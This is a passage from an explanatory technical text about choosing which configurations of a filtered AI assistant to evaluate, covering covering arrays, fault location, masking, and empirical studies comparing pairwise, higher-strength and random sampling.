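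total failure rate ≤ harmful compliance at the loosest + over-refusal at the strictest.

If those two rates are 0.3% and 0.5%, every configuration in that condition has a failure rate of at most 0.8%. If they are 0.8% each, the upper limit of 1.6% is inconclusive, and the evaluator has to calculate each configuration's failure rate from the stored scores.

### When blocking changes what happens next

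Both shortcuts assume that a block is the end of the matter. In many products it isn't.

Suppose the assistant tries again whenever a filter blocks its response. The first draft is the harmless advice about stab wounds, with a violence score of 0.7. With the filter off, the user receives it. At "block most", the filter rejects it and the model writes a second draft, which passes with a violence score of 0.1 but contains dangerous medical advice. The stricter setting has caused harmful compliance that the looser one avoided, so the monotonicity argument fails. Storing one response per request is also no longer enough. If the model starts afresh on each retry, the evaluator can store several drafts and work out which one the user would receive. But if the program tells the model why its first draft was blocked, the second draft depends on which filter blocked the first, so the filters become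 part of the generation condition.

Routing causes a similar problem. Stricter classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would send more requests to its weaker fallback model, which might handle some of them worse. An evaluator can store both models' answers, but can't assume that the strictest setting gives the least harmful output.

Even without retries, the simple version of the method fails for long conversations, because a blocked answer leaves a different history from a delivered one. If the user's messages follow a fixed script and every block produces the same notice, there are only two possible histories after the first turn and four after the second. The evaluator could then cover a three-turn conversation by storing 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 responses. Ten turns would take 1,023 responses, and real users rephrase their questions instead of following a script.

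Agents are the hardest case. If a filter on a tool's responses, like the one Microsoft offers, blocks a web page, the agent may search again, find another page and do something different. Suppose the example assistant applied all five filters to the text its tools returned. Each filter setting could then change what the model reads, and so what it writes. The 9 generation conditions without tools would remain unchanged, but all 6,240 configurations with tools would become separate conditions, for a total of 6,249. At 1,000 requests each, that is over 6 million agent runs, so the evaluator would once again have to choose which configurations to test.

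## Covering arrays and what they guarantee

An evaluator who can't run every configuration can run a *covering array*, a list of configurations in which, for any t settings, every combination of their values appears at least once. The number t is the array's *strength*. An array of strength 2 covers every pair of values from any two settings, and testers call this *pairwise testing*.

Take a product with just three on/off settings, A, B and C, where 1 means on and 0 means off. It has eight configurations, and these four cover every pair:

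| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11). If the product fails whenever A is on and B is off, the test in row 3 will fail. Every other combination of two settings also appears in at least one row, so four tests are enough to catch any fault that depends on two settings.

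However, the list leaves out 111. If the product fails only when all three settings are on, all four tests will pass despite the fault. A strength 3 array would catch it, but with three settings that means running all eight configurations.

### Covering arrays and orthogonal arrays

*Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) uses the notation CA(N; t, k, v) for a covering array with N rows and k columns, one for each setting, where every setting has v values. For every choice of t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of values must appear in at least one row. The array above is a CA(4; 2, 3, 2).

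Statisticians often use a stricter design called an *orthogonal array*, in which every combination of values in any t columns appears the same number of times. The four rows above also form an orthogonal array, because each pair appears exactly once. This balance makes it easier to compare averages, for example to estimate how much turning A on changes the failure rate.

Balance can require many more rows, though. Grömping (2024), in *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software*, gives the example of six settings with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 values, which make 3,360 configurations. An orthogonal array of strength 2 needs 1,680 rows, while a covering array needs only 56. The orthogonal array is so large because, for every pair of settings, each combination of values must appear equally often. The number of rows must therefore be a multiple of 7 × 8 = 56, of 5 × 8 = 40, of 2 × 8 = 16,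 and so on for all the pairs, and the smallest such number is 1,680.

### How many rows an array needs

A covering array must have at least as many rows as the product of the t largest value counts. This is because each row contains exactly one combination of values for the t settings with the most values, and every such combination has to appear. In Grömping's example, the two largest counts are 8 and 7, so a pairwise array needs at least 56 rows.

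An upper limit comes from filling in a table at random. Suppose there are 20 on/off settings and the evaluator flips a fair coin for every entry. There are 190 ways to pick two settings, and each has four combinations of values, which makes 760 pairs to cover. A random row contains a particular pair with probability 1/4, so N rows all miss it with probability 0.75ᴺ. The average number of missing pairs is therefore

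760 × 0.75ᴺ.

With 24 rows, this is about 0.76. If every possible table missed at least one pair, the average would be at least one. Some 24-row table must therefore miss none, which makes it a covering array. The same calculation shows that at least 24% of random tables with 24 rows would work, so a few attempts should find one. For general t, k and v, the condition that Sarkar and Colbourn use is

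C(k, t) × vᵗ × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ < 1,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t settings from k.

The smallest array is much smaller than this. For pairs of on/off settings, mathematicians found the exact minimum in the 1970s. It is the smallest N for which k is no larger than C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Seven rows can handle up to 15 settings and eight rows up to 35, so 20 settings need only eight rows out of 1,048,576 possible configurations. As of 2016, no such formula was known for any other strength or number of values.

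The number of rows grows very slowly as settings are added:

| On/off settings | Configurations | Fewest rows that cover every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 14 |

This growth is logarithmic. Doubling the number of settings roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but each random row covers on average a quarter of the pairs still missing, so five extra rows are enough to cut the number missing by a factor of four. The random method therefore needs about five more rows for each doubling, whether from 20 settings to 40 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

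The number of rows can't stay constant as settings are added, however. If two settings had identical columns, they would always be on together or off together, and the array would miss the other two combinations. Every column must therefore be different, and N rows allow only 2ᴺ different columns.

Raising the strength costs far more than adding settings. These are the figures for 20 on/off settings:

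| Strength | Rows needed at least | Rows that are enough by the random argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 69 |
| 4 | 16 | 175 |
| 5 | 32 | 414 |
| 6 | 64 | 935 |

Each step up in strength halves the chance that a random row contains a particular combination if each setting has two values, and quarters it if each has four. The example assistant has five filters with four values each, so covering all pairs takes at least 4² = 16 rows, covering all triples takes at least 4³ = 64, and covering all groups of four takes at least 4⁴ = 256.

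### Building an array one setting at a time

Finding the smallest array can be very hard, so most tools produce a reasonably small one instead. Some algorithms, such as AETG, add one row at a time and try to make each new row cover as many missing combinations as possible. Sarkar and Colbourn describe a version called the density algorithm, which always picks a row that covers at least as many missing combinations as a random row would on average. For 20 on/off settings, this method guarantees a pairwise array of at most 20 rows.

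Other algorithms add one setting at a time. Grömping calls this family IPO, for "in parameter order". Here is how it works for pairs of four on/off settings, A, B, C and D:

1. List every combination of the first two settings: 00, 01, 10 and 11.
2. Add C. Go down the rows and give C whichever value covers more missing pairs, choosing 0 if there is a tie. The first row gets 0. In the second row, C = 0 would add only one new pair (B on with C off), because the first row already has A off with C off. C = 1 would add two, so the second row gets 1. Continuing in this way gives 000, 011, 101 and 110, the array from the start of this section.
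3. Add D by the same rule. The rows become 0000, 0111, 1010 and 1101.
4. Look for missing pairs. D now has the same value as B in every row, so the array lacks B off with D on, and B on with D off. No single row can contain both, so the algorithm adds two rows, –0–1 and –1–0. A dash is a *don't care* value, which the tester can fill in freely.

The result has six rows, but five are enough. If D had been 0, 0, 0 and 1 in step 3, the array would have lacked three pairs: D on with A off, D on with B off, and D on with C on. Adding the row 0011 would have covered all three. The algorithm missed this solution because it always chose the value that covered the most pairs at that moment. For higher strengths, the method (known as IPOG) starts with all combinations of the first t settings and continues in the same way.

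Building a large array can also take too much memory. With 54 settings, three values each and strength 6, a program that keeps track of every combination has to store nearly 19 billion of them. Sarkar and Colbourn avoid this with two stages. The first generates 12,402 random rows, and the second adds one row for each combination still missing. This guarantees an array of at most 13,162 rows, while the best one known at the time had 17,197.

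### Unequal settings and forbidden combinations

Real settings rarely all have the same number of values. Kampel (2024), in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, defines a *mixed-level* covering array, which keeps the same coverage rule but lets the number of values differ between columns. Adding settings with few values can require almost no extra rows. Grömping notes that 56 rows are enough for at least 600 on/off settings alongside the settings with 3, 5, 7 and 8 values.

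A *variable-strength* array covers some groups of settings more thoroughly than others. The evaluator of the example assistant might want to cover all 18 generation conditions, but only pairs of settings elsewhere, which would take at least 18 rows.

Constraints make a covering array harder to build, because it must contain only valid configurations and still cover every valid combination. Building an ordinary array and deleting the invalid rows doesn't work. Suppose the only row that combines minors with tools is invalid because it also turns the violence filter off. Deleting that row removes the only test of minors with tools. The algorithm therefore has to take the constraints into account while it builds the array.

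Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, studied this problem for pairs of on/off settings. Once some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Extra constraints can also change the minimum in either direction. Their example has five settings:

| Forbidden pairs | Fewest rows |
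|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Setting 4 on with setting 5 off | 6 |
| The same, plus setting 3 on with setting 5 off | 5 |
| The same, plus setting 2 on with setting 5 off | 6 |

A constraint that forbids one pair of values can save a row because there is one fewer pair to cover, but it can also require an extra row because it limits which values can share a row.

Serra and colleagues developed an exact method based on integer programming, which expresses the problem as equations and inequalities with whole-number unknowns. They also developed a faster method that isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. They tested both on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 settings. Whenever the exact method found the minimum, the faster one did too, and it solved more than twice as many problems overall.

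In 76 of the 300 problems, the constraints contradicted one another, so no configuration was valid. ACTS, a testing tool from the US standards agency NIST, still produced an array for each one. An evaluator should therefore use a solver to check that the product has a valid configuration before trusting a generated array.

The new method handles only on/off settings, so it can't find the minimum for the example assistant.

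### A 19-row array for the example assistant

Without constraints, the assistant's nine settings have 397 pairs of values. The rule for minors forbids ten of them ("off" and "block few" for each of the five filters), and the rule for tools forbids one. That leaves 386 valid pairs to cover.

The product rule gives a lower limit of 16 rows, but the constraints raise it to 17. In a 16-row array, each of the 16 value pairs for any two filters would have to appear exactly once. Minors need at least three rows, one for each effort level, and in those rows each filter has only two permitted values. Each filter must therefore have the same value in at least two of the three rows. There are five filters but only three ways to choose two of the rows, so at least two filters must repeat their values in the same two rows. Those filters' pair of values would then appear twice, and the 16 rows could not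 cover all 16 pairs.

The following 19 rows cover all 386 pairs. "Few", "some" and "most" stand for "block few", "block some" and "block most", and "professionals" means verified professionals.

| Row | Harassment | Hate speech | Sexual content | Violence | Dangerous instructions | Tier | Tools | Classifier | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | most | most | most | off | off | adults | on | on | high |
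| 2 | most | some | some | some | few | professionals | on | on | high |
| 3 | most | off | off | most | most | professionals | off | off | high |
| 4 | most | few | few | few | some | professionals | off | off | low |
| 5 | some | most | some | few | most | adults | off | off | high |
| 6 | some | some | most | most | some | professionals | off | off | medium |
| 7 | some | off | few | some | off | professionals | on | on | low |
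| 8 | some | few | off | off | few | professionals | on | on | low |
| 9 | off | most | off | some | some | professionals | off | off | low |
| 10 | off | some | few | off | most | adults | off | off | medium |
| 11 | off | off | most | few | few | adults | on | on | medium |
| 12 | off | few | some | most | off | adults | on | on | high |
| 13 | few | most | few | most | few | professionals | off | off | high |
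| 14 | few | some | off | few | off | adults | off | off | medium |
| 15 | few | off | some | off | some | adults | on | on | low |
| 16 | few | few | most | some | most | adults | on | on | medium |
| 17 | some | some | most | most | most | minors | on | on | low |
| 18 | most | most | some | some | some | minors | off | on | medium |
| 19 | some | some | some | some | some | minors | off | off | high |

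The first 16 rows form an orthogonal array for the five filters. The last three cover the minors tier and supply the pairs of filter and effort values that the first 16 lack. The minimum is therefore 17, 18 or 19 rows.

These 19 rows are about 0.1% of the valid configurations. If the filters act only on finished responses, it is still better to run the 18 generation conditions and store the responses. The array becomes useful when the assistant also filters text from tools.

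Covering every pair of values still leaves many combinations of three untested. No row combines verified professionals, tools on and medium effort, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three, even though it would affect 1,024 valid configurations. The assistant has 2,824 valid triples of values. Each row contains 84 triples, so 19 rows can cover at most 1,596 of them, or 57%.

### Finding the guilty combination

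When a row fails, the evaluator knows that something is wrong but not which settings caused it. Suppose that one faulty pair always causes a failure, and that only row 17 fails. That row contains 36 pairs. Twenty-seven of them also appear in rows that passed, so they can't be the cause. Nine suspects remain:

- minors with low effort, with tools on, or with the sexual content, violence or dangerous instructions filter at "block most";
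- low effort with the hate speech filter at "block some", or with any of those other three filters at "block most".

The evaluator can now run row 17 again with medium effort. If it still fails, none of the five pairs that include low effort is the cause, which leaves four pairs, all involving minors. If it passes, the cause is one of the five pairs with low effort. The evaluator can soon identify which pair causes the failure by making more changes of this kind. Grömping describes the same elimination process for the 56-row array, where a failure in row 10 alone leaves one possible cause and a failure in row 36 alone leaves three.

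Some arrays make these follow-up tests unnecessary. *Locating and Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults* (Colbourn and McClary, 2009) defines two kinds, both designed for cases where at most d combinations of t values are faulty.

In a *locating array*, different sets of faulty combinations always produce different sets of failing rows. The pattern of failures therefore has only one explanation, but the evaluator may have to search through many possible sets to find it.

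A *detecting array* makes faulty combinations easy to find. Every harmless combination appears in at least one row that contains no faulty combination, and that row passes. The evaluator rules out every combination that appears in a passing row, and the remaining combinations are faulty.

A covering array with extra strength can also identify a single faulty pair. Kampel gives a 12-row array of strength 3 for 11 on/off settings, and no smaller array covers all of their triples. Suppose the faulty pair is A on with B on, and the evaluator wants to rule out C on with D off. Because the array covers every triple, some row has C on, D off and A off. That row can't contain the faulty pair, so it passes, which shows that C on with D off is harmless. The same argument works for a harmless pair that shares a setting with the faulty one. To rule out A on with C on, the evaluator needs a row with A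 on, C on and B off, which the array also contains.

The limit d is essential. Colbourn, Fan and Horsley (2015) point out in *Fault Location and Resolvable Set Systems* that if any number of combinations may be faulty, even running every configuration can't identify them. For example, suppose the product fails whenever A is on. The faulty pairs could be (A on, B on) and (A on, B off), or they could be (A on, C on) and (A on, C off). Both explanations predict the same failures.

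Constraints can also make faults impossible to tell apart. If the operator required tools and the output classifier to be on or off together, no test could distinguish a fault in "minors with tools on" from one in "minors with the classifier on". *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) adapts locating arrays to products with forbidden combinations and presents an algorithm that can handle problems of practical size. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) extends detecting arrays in the same way.

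### The conditions of the guarantee

If every row of a strength t array passes, the evaluator can conclude that no valid configuration has a fault involving t or fewer settings. Any such fault would be triggered by a combination of values that appears in some row, and that row would have failed. This conclusion holds only under five conditions.

1. **The fault involves at most t settings.** The array above can miss a fault that needs verified professionals, tools and medium effort together. How often real faults need three or more settings is a matter for evidence from past software failures.

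2. **The fault shows whenever its values occur together.** Kampel's definition of a failure-inducing combination requires every test that contains it to fail, whatever the other settings are. Kampel also assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often break this assumption, so a single pass doesn't clear a combination.

3. **The tests provoke the fault.** Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of a program that fails when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who tries pressures of 20 and 40 with volumes of 200 and 400 covers every pair on the list, but never triggers the fault. An AI evaluator also needs the right requests, such as questions about surgery to expose an overly strict violence filter.

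4. **The grader recognises the failure.** A row can produce dangerous medical advice and still pass if the grader thinks the advice is sound.

5. **No other setting hides the fault.** Testers call this problem *masking*.

In the 19-row array, only row 8 has tools on and the sexual content filter off. Suppose this pair leads the assistant to copy sexually explicit abuse from a web page, and the output classifier misses it. Row 8 still passes because its harassment filter is set to "block some" and stops the response. A customer with the same two values but the harassment filter off would receive the abuse.

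Because of masking, a fault that involves two settings causes a visible failure only with a particular combination of three. A strength 3 array would include a test with tools on and both filters off, though a fourth setting could still hide the failure. The BusyBox example showed another form of masking, in which a switched-off option kept the faulty code out of the program.

One failure can also hide another. If the assistant in row 8 refuses every request, the evaluator discovers the over-refusal but learns nothing about what the assistant would have written if it had complied. The row still counts as covering 36 pairs, although the evaluator has tested none of them for harmful compliance. After the developer fixes the over-refusal, the evaluator needs to run the row again.

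An evaluator can reduce the risk of masking by testing each combination in several different rows, which also gives more chances to catch a failure that occurs only some of the time. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) studies arrays in which every combination appears at least λ times, where the evaluator chooses λ. Requiring each pair to appear twice would raise the product-rule limit for the assistant from 16 rows to 32.

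Even so, the harassment filter could be strict in both rows. If the evaluator can read responses before the filters block them, as in the method with stored responses, the filters can't hide what the model wrote. Otherwise, the evaluator can add a copy of row 8 with the harassment filter off.

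## What software faults show about pairwise testing

If every row of a pairwise array passes, the evaluator can rule out consistent faults that involve one or two settings. How useful this is depends on how many faults involve three or more. Between 1999 and 2004, NIST, the US standards agency, studied this by reviewing records of past software failures. It found that most failures involve one or two settings and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern it calls the *interaction rule*. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all failures involve at most six settings.

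### How many settings a failure needs

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, counts the conditions that had to hold at the same time for each failure to occur. It gives the example of a microwave oven failure that needs two conditions, power set to "High" and time set to 20 minutes.

Their 2004 paper brings together several sets of records, one of which covers 15 years of recalls of medical devices with software faults. Only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault. Testing pairs of conditions would have been enough to expose the fault in 97% of those 109. In the other three, the fault appeared only when more than two conditions were combined, and the most complex required four.

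The figure for the full set could be anywhere from 31%, if pairs were enough for none of the other 233 recalls, to 99%, if they were enough for all of them.

Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, counted conditions in bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The 2004 paper added error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data, and Kuhn and colleagues gave the breakdown for that system in 2008:

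| Software | Reports reviewed | One condition | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 194 | 29% | 76% | 95% |
| Web server | 171 | 42% | 70% | 89% |
| NASA database | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% |

No failure in these records needed more than six conditions.

Pairwise testing did less well on the software that planned activities for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct and workable plan, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. Kuhn and Reilly note that pairwise tests found only 20% more errors there than trying each value once.

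Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, offer an explanation for the general pattern. Programs contain many branches, where the code checks a condition to decide what to do next, such as "if tools are on and the classifier is off, refuse to start". If most branches check only one or two settings, then one or two settings will be enough to trigger a failure in most faulty branches. Their model combines the distribution of these conditions with the share of combinations already tested, and it closely reproduces the observed percentages.

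This explanation applies to the code around a language model. It gives no reason to expect the same pattern in the model's responses, because a neural network doesn't generate text through branches of this kind.

Even for ordinary code, the percentages support a claim about every configuration less strongly than they might seem to. Suppose a product has 20 faults, and each independently has a 93% chance of needing no more than two particular settings to trigger it. The chance that this is true of all 20, so that a pairwise array would cover them all, is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%.

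### Which failures get into the records

Bug reports describe the failures that somebody noticed, and those may be the simple ones. Kuhn and Reilly point out that the reports don't describe how thoroughly anyone had tested the software. If testers changed only one setting at a time, they would report many failures triggered by one condition and few triggered by three, whatever faults the program contained.

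Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* covers only failures that led to recalls but caused no death or injury, so it leaves out the worst ones. The 109 recalls they could classify may also have involved simpler failures than the recalls they couldn't, because a failure with one obvious trigger is easier to describe clearly.

Other errors make the count too high. Bug reports for the web server often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered. Kuhn and Reilly counted the listed settings, so some failures that appeared to need six conditions may have needed fewer. They also couldn't classify some reports. Their published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of bugs out of 194 or 171, so they probably left those reports out of the calculation.

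Kuhn and colleagues looked for but did not find evidence that failures in finished products are more complex than those in software still under development, as we would expect if testers find the simple faults first. Pairs were enough to trigger a larger share of the failures in medical devices already in use than of those in the browser, the server or the NASA database, which were all still in development. This is some evidence against a strong selection effect, although the medical programs were also smaller.

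A failure that depends on only one condition can still be hard to find. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its software failed to convert a number. The failure required only a horizontal velocity higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. A covering array would have caught the problem only if somebody had included such a velocity in the values to test.

### Bach and Schroeder's objection

By 2006, pairwise testing was popular enough to attract a backlash. Bach and Schroeder (2006) subtitled their paper *Pairwise Testing* "A Best Practice That Isn't". Bach calls combinatorial testing one of his favourite things, but he objects to the hype, which he thinks any serious tester should debunk. In *Pitfalls Of Pairwise Testing*, Juvvala (2013) admits using Bach's pairwise tool without questioning its premise, and quotes Bach and Schroeder's advice: "Develop skill, take ownership, but do not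 trust 'Best Practice'".

A tester writing on the website DevelopSense had been planning pairwise tests for a product, but later decided that they would have revealed nothing about the problems that mattered. He concluded that he should have been using the product and watching what it did. The company released the product four months late, withdrew it, and released it again about six months after that.

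The 19-row array for the example assistant shows the danger of trusting pairwise testing too much. Many customers with adult users might turn the output classifier on and leave tools off. Of the 18,720 valid configurations, 6,144, almost a third, have those two settings and are for adults or professionals. The array contains none of them. Row 18 covers that pair of settings, but it is for minors, and every row for adults or professionals with the classifier on also has tools on. The array still covers every pair, as its definition requires. A tester who thought about how customers use the product would add two rows with the classifier on and tools off, one for adults and one for professionals.

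NIST's researchers agree that testing pairs is not enough, but their solution is to test larger combinations of settings. Kuhn and colleagues recommended covering all combinations of four to six settings, depending on how reliable the software has to be. NIST still gives this advice, but acknowledges that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

Kuhn and colleagues support the recommendation with a test on part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The module has 12 inputs with 460,800 possible combinations. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 faulty versions, for example by replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". Pairwise tests detected only 53% of the faults, while tests that covered combinations of up to five inputs detected all of them. The percentages may differ for natural faults, since these were planted. Still, 53% is far below the 93% for the NASA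 database, and an evaluator with a new kind of product cannot know in advance which figure will be closer to their own.

Testing at higher strength is practical when a computer can check each result. Covering every combination of two to six inputs took 17,000 tests, which the researchers generated and ran in a few minutes. They could do this because a program worked out the correct output for each test from a formal specification they had written.

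An AI evaluator has no such specification and needs many graded responses for each configuration. For the example assistant, an array of strength 4 needs at least 256 rows, and one of strength 6 needs at least 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072. At 1,000 requests per row, strength 4 requires at least 256,000 responses and strength 6 at least about 3.1 million.

### Sampling methods on 135 known faults

Bug reports can show how many settings it took to trigger past failures, but an evaluator also needs to know whether a covering array finds more faults than other ways of choosing configurations. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) compared ten methods on 135 known faults in 24 open-source C programs, including Linux and Firefox.

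In these programs, options determine which lines of code the compiler includes. One of the faults is in Libpng, an image library. An option called SPLT adds code that uses a variable the program creates only if another option, POINTER, is on. With SPLT on and POINTER off, the program doesn't compile. Testing with every option on and then every option off would miss this fault, but a pairwise sample would include the combination that causes it.

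Using faults found by pairwise testing would have biased the comparison in its favour, so Medeiros and colleagues used faults that developers had found and fixed, or that tools had found by analysing all configurations at once. For each method, they checked whether the sample included a configuration that contained the fault. They assumed that a tester who ran that configuration would notice the problem.

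The simplest methods did surprisingly well. Testing with as many options on as possible, and then with as few as possible, included 78% to 80% of the faults. Every covering method, from pairs upwards, included more than 92%, and arrays of strength 5 and 6 included all 135. Random sampling included an average of 124, or 92%.

Random and pairwise sampling found similar percentages of the faults, but random sampling needed more configurations per fault. The random result also needs qualification because the researchers drew a separate sample for each source file, and many files depend on only a few options. If a file had few enough combinations, the random method took all of them.

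The faults themselves broadly followed the interaction rule:

| Options that must have particular values | Faults |
|---|---|
| One | 75 |
| Two | 38 |
| Three | 12 |
| Four or more | 10 |

One fault appeared only when seven options were off. In the same year, Kacker and Kuhn wrote that nobody had reported a failure involving more than six variables. The strength 6 arrays still included the combination that triggers this fault, because each row of an array also contains many larger combinations that the array isn't guaranteed to cover.

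In an extra experiment, Medeiros and colleagues ran an automated code checker on a different group of programs and counted its warnings. One warning, in the video library Xine-lib, appeared only with eight options off. The strength 6 arrays missed it, but the simple method that turns off as many options as possible found it. Six is therefore best understood as a typical upper limit with exceptions, and adding a few extreme configurations to any covering array takes little extra testing.

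### What constraints do to the comparison

The results above ignore constraints between options. Medeiros and colleagues repeated the comparison with constraints included for the 47 faults from Linux and BusyBox, a collection of command-line tools. The version of Linux they used has 293,826 constraints.

They couldn't produce an array of strength 3 for Linux because their computer ran out of memory at 120 gigabytes. A developer of another tool estimated that the job could take months and would need a 1.6-terabyte table just to keep track of the combinations.

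Pairwise sampling still ran, but the tool took shortcuts and missed some valid pairs. It included 33 of the 47 faults, using about 30 configurations per file, while random sampling included 39 with about four per file. A pairwise method that covered every valid pair would have included all the faults that needed only two options, so the tool was partly responsible for the worse result.

An evaluator can avoid that problem by checking the finished array instead of trusting the program that made it. This is easy for the example assistant because there are only 386 valid pairs to look for.

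The same experiment revealed another weakness in counts of conditions, which change with what researchers include even when the faults stay the same. In Linux, configuration options also determine whether a file is compiled. A single option was enough to expose 40% of the faults when the researchers ignored this step, but only 17% when they included the options needed to compile the file. Likewise, an evaluator who counts only the settings on a menu will get a lower number than one who also counts the user's language, the topic and the length of the conversation.

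### Every configuration of JHipster

All of these comparisons rely on faults that were already known. Halin and colleagues avoided this limitation in their JHipster study by running all 26,256 configurations (their paper also gives the total as 26,257). Of these, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. Six faults accounted for all but 242 of the failures, and the researchers traced those 242 to their own test environment.

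Five of the faults required a combination of two options, and one required a combination of four. A fault caused by a missing component broke 3,519 configurations that combined the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool. Another fault affected only the 128 configurations that combined the MongoDB database with logging in through a social network.

The researchers had the full results, so they could work out what they would have found with any smaller sample. The figures below for random sampling are averages over many samples.

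| Configurations run | How chosen | Failing configurations | Faults found, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | by the developers | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | at random | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 41 | pairwise | 14 | 5 |
| 41 | at random | 14.6 | 4.49 |
| 126 | strength 3 | 52 | 6 |
| 126 | at random | 45.0 | 5.28 |
| 574 | as many options on, or off, as possible | 190 | 2 |

The developers' 12 configurations did very poorly here, but the team had a sensible reason for choosing them. It could run only a few automatic tests, so it used them on the most popular options rather than on ones like Gradle, which fewer than 20% of installations used. One developer argued that a random sample might miss a problem in a very popular option, which would force the team to make an emergency release. Their tests supported a claim about what most users would experience, but not one about every configuration, over a third of which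 were broken.

The study also provides some reassurance about bug reports. The researchers withheld their findings to see whether JHipster's users would discover the same problems. Users and developers found the main faults on their own. The faults they didn't report affected only a few configurations, but those are still failures for an evaluator who cares about every configuration.

### Counting faults or counting failures

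At 41 configurations, the random samples found slightly more failing configurations than the pairwise sample, but fewer faults.

Counting failures gives more weight to faults that affect more configurations. The MariaDB fault accounts for about 37% of failing configurations, while the MongoDB fault accounts for just over 1%. A method can therefore find many failures by hitting the same fault repeatedly. The clearest case is the last row of the table, where 574 configurations produced 190 failures but revealed only two faults. The 126 configurations of strength 3 produced 52 failures and revealed all six.

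A developer who wants to repair the product should generally care more about faults than failures, since one repair can fix thousands of configurations. In JHipster, developers could usually work out the cause from a single failure. When the cause is harder to identify, extra failures help because they show which settings the failing configurations have in common. Halin and colleagues did this with a statistical method that searched for combinations of options that always led to failure.

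A customer cares less about the number of faults than about whether their chosen configuration works. If an evaluator finds five of the six faults, between 128 and 3,519 configurations could still be broken, depending on which fault was missed.

### Why random sampling is a strong baseline

Random sampling does well because a large fault is hard to miss. If a fault affects a share p of the valid configurations, the chance that n random ones all avoid it is about

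(1 − p)ⁿ.

The MariaDB fault affects 13.4% of JHipster's configurations, so a random sample of 41 configurations misses it about 0.3% of the time. The MongoDB fault affects 0.49%, and a sample of the same size misses it about 82% of the time. The chances of finding each of the six faults add up to an expected 4.6 faults per sample, close to the measured average of 4.49.

In random sampling, the number of options a fault needs matters only through its effect on p. The fault that needs four options affects 1,468 configurations, so a random sample of 41 finds it about 91% of the time. Random sampling is much less likely to find the MongoDB fault, even though that fault needs only two options. A pairwise array is certain to include the MongoDB fault, however few configurations have it, but may miss the fault that needs four options.

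Random samples also cover most combinations of a few settings. Kuhn and colleagues consider ten settings with four values each. Their algorithm covers every combination of values for any three settings in 151 tests, whereas random testing needs about 914. But a random test contains any particular combination of three values with probability 1/64, so 151 random tests cover about 91% of the combinations on average. Random testing needs most of the other 763 tests just to cover the last few.

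Both methods would leave gaps in a test of the example assistant. Nineteen configurations drawn at random have a 74% chance of including none for minors, while the 19-row array always includes three. The array leaves out the large group of adult and professional configurations with the classifier on and tools off, but the random sample is almost certain to include at least one of them.

An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both methods by running the array and then adding random configurations. The array guarantees coverage of the pairs and the small groups, and the random configurations can catch large faults that depend on three or more settings. Anyone who proposes a cleverer method should show that it finds more faults than a random sample of the same size.

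### Judging a test list before running it

An evaluator who can run only one of several lists of configurations needs to know which list is likely to find the most faults. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that predicts this. They used eight open-source programs and more than 270,000 lists of 2 to 50 tests. They built some lists at random and others by repeatedly adding whichever of 30 random candidates differed most from the tests already chosen.

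The share of valid value combinations that a list covers was the best predictor and one of the simplest. It worked best for combinations of three settings. Coverage of pairs tends to reach 100% too quickly to distinguish good lists from better ones. With four or more settings, there are so many combinations that every short list covers only a small fraction of them.

For the purely random lists, coverage of triples explained 59% of the variation in faults found, averaged over 32 versions of the test problem. The figure varied widely between versions, and was about 95% for one built from the text search program grep but 4% for one built from the compression program gzip.

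Even the average correlation probably overstates how well coverage predicts fault detection. Longer lists cover more combinations and find more faults, so some of the correlation may come from list length. For Linux, BusyBox and the website software Drupal, the researchers also counted a fault as found whenever a list included one of the value combinations that caused it, so better coverage was bound to help. The five other programs provide a more independent test, because the researchers ran the lists on versions of the code with planted faults.

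The study didn't include covering arrays, so it doesn't show whether they find more faults than random lists of the same length. It does suggest choosing between pairwise arrays of the same length by how many triples they include. For the example assistant, many different 19-row arrays cover all 386 pairs, but they can differ in how many of the 2,824 valid triples they include. A computer can count those triples for thousands of candidate arrays before the evaluator sends the first request.

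## From pass or fail to failure rates

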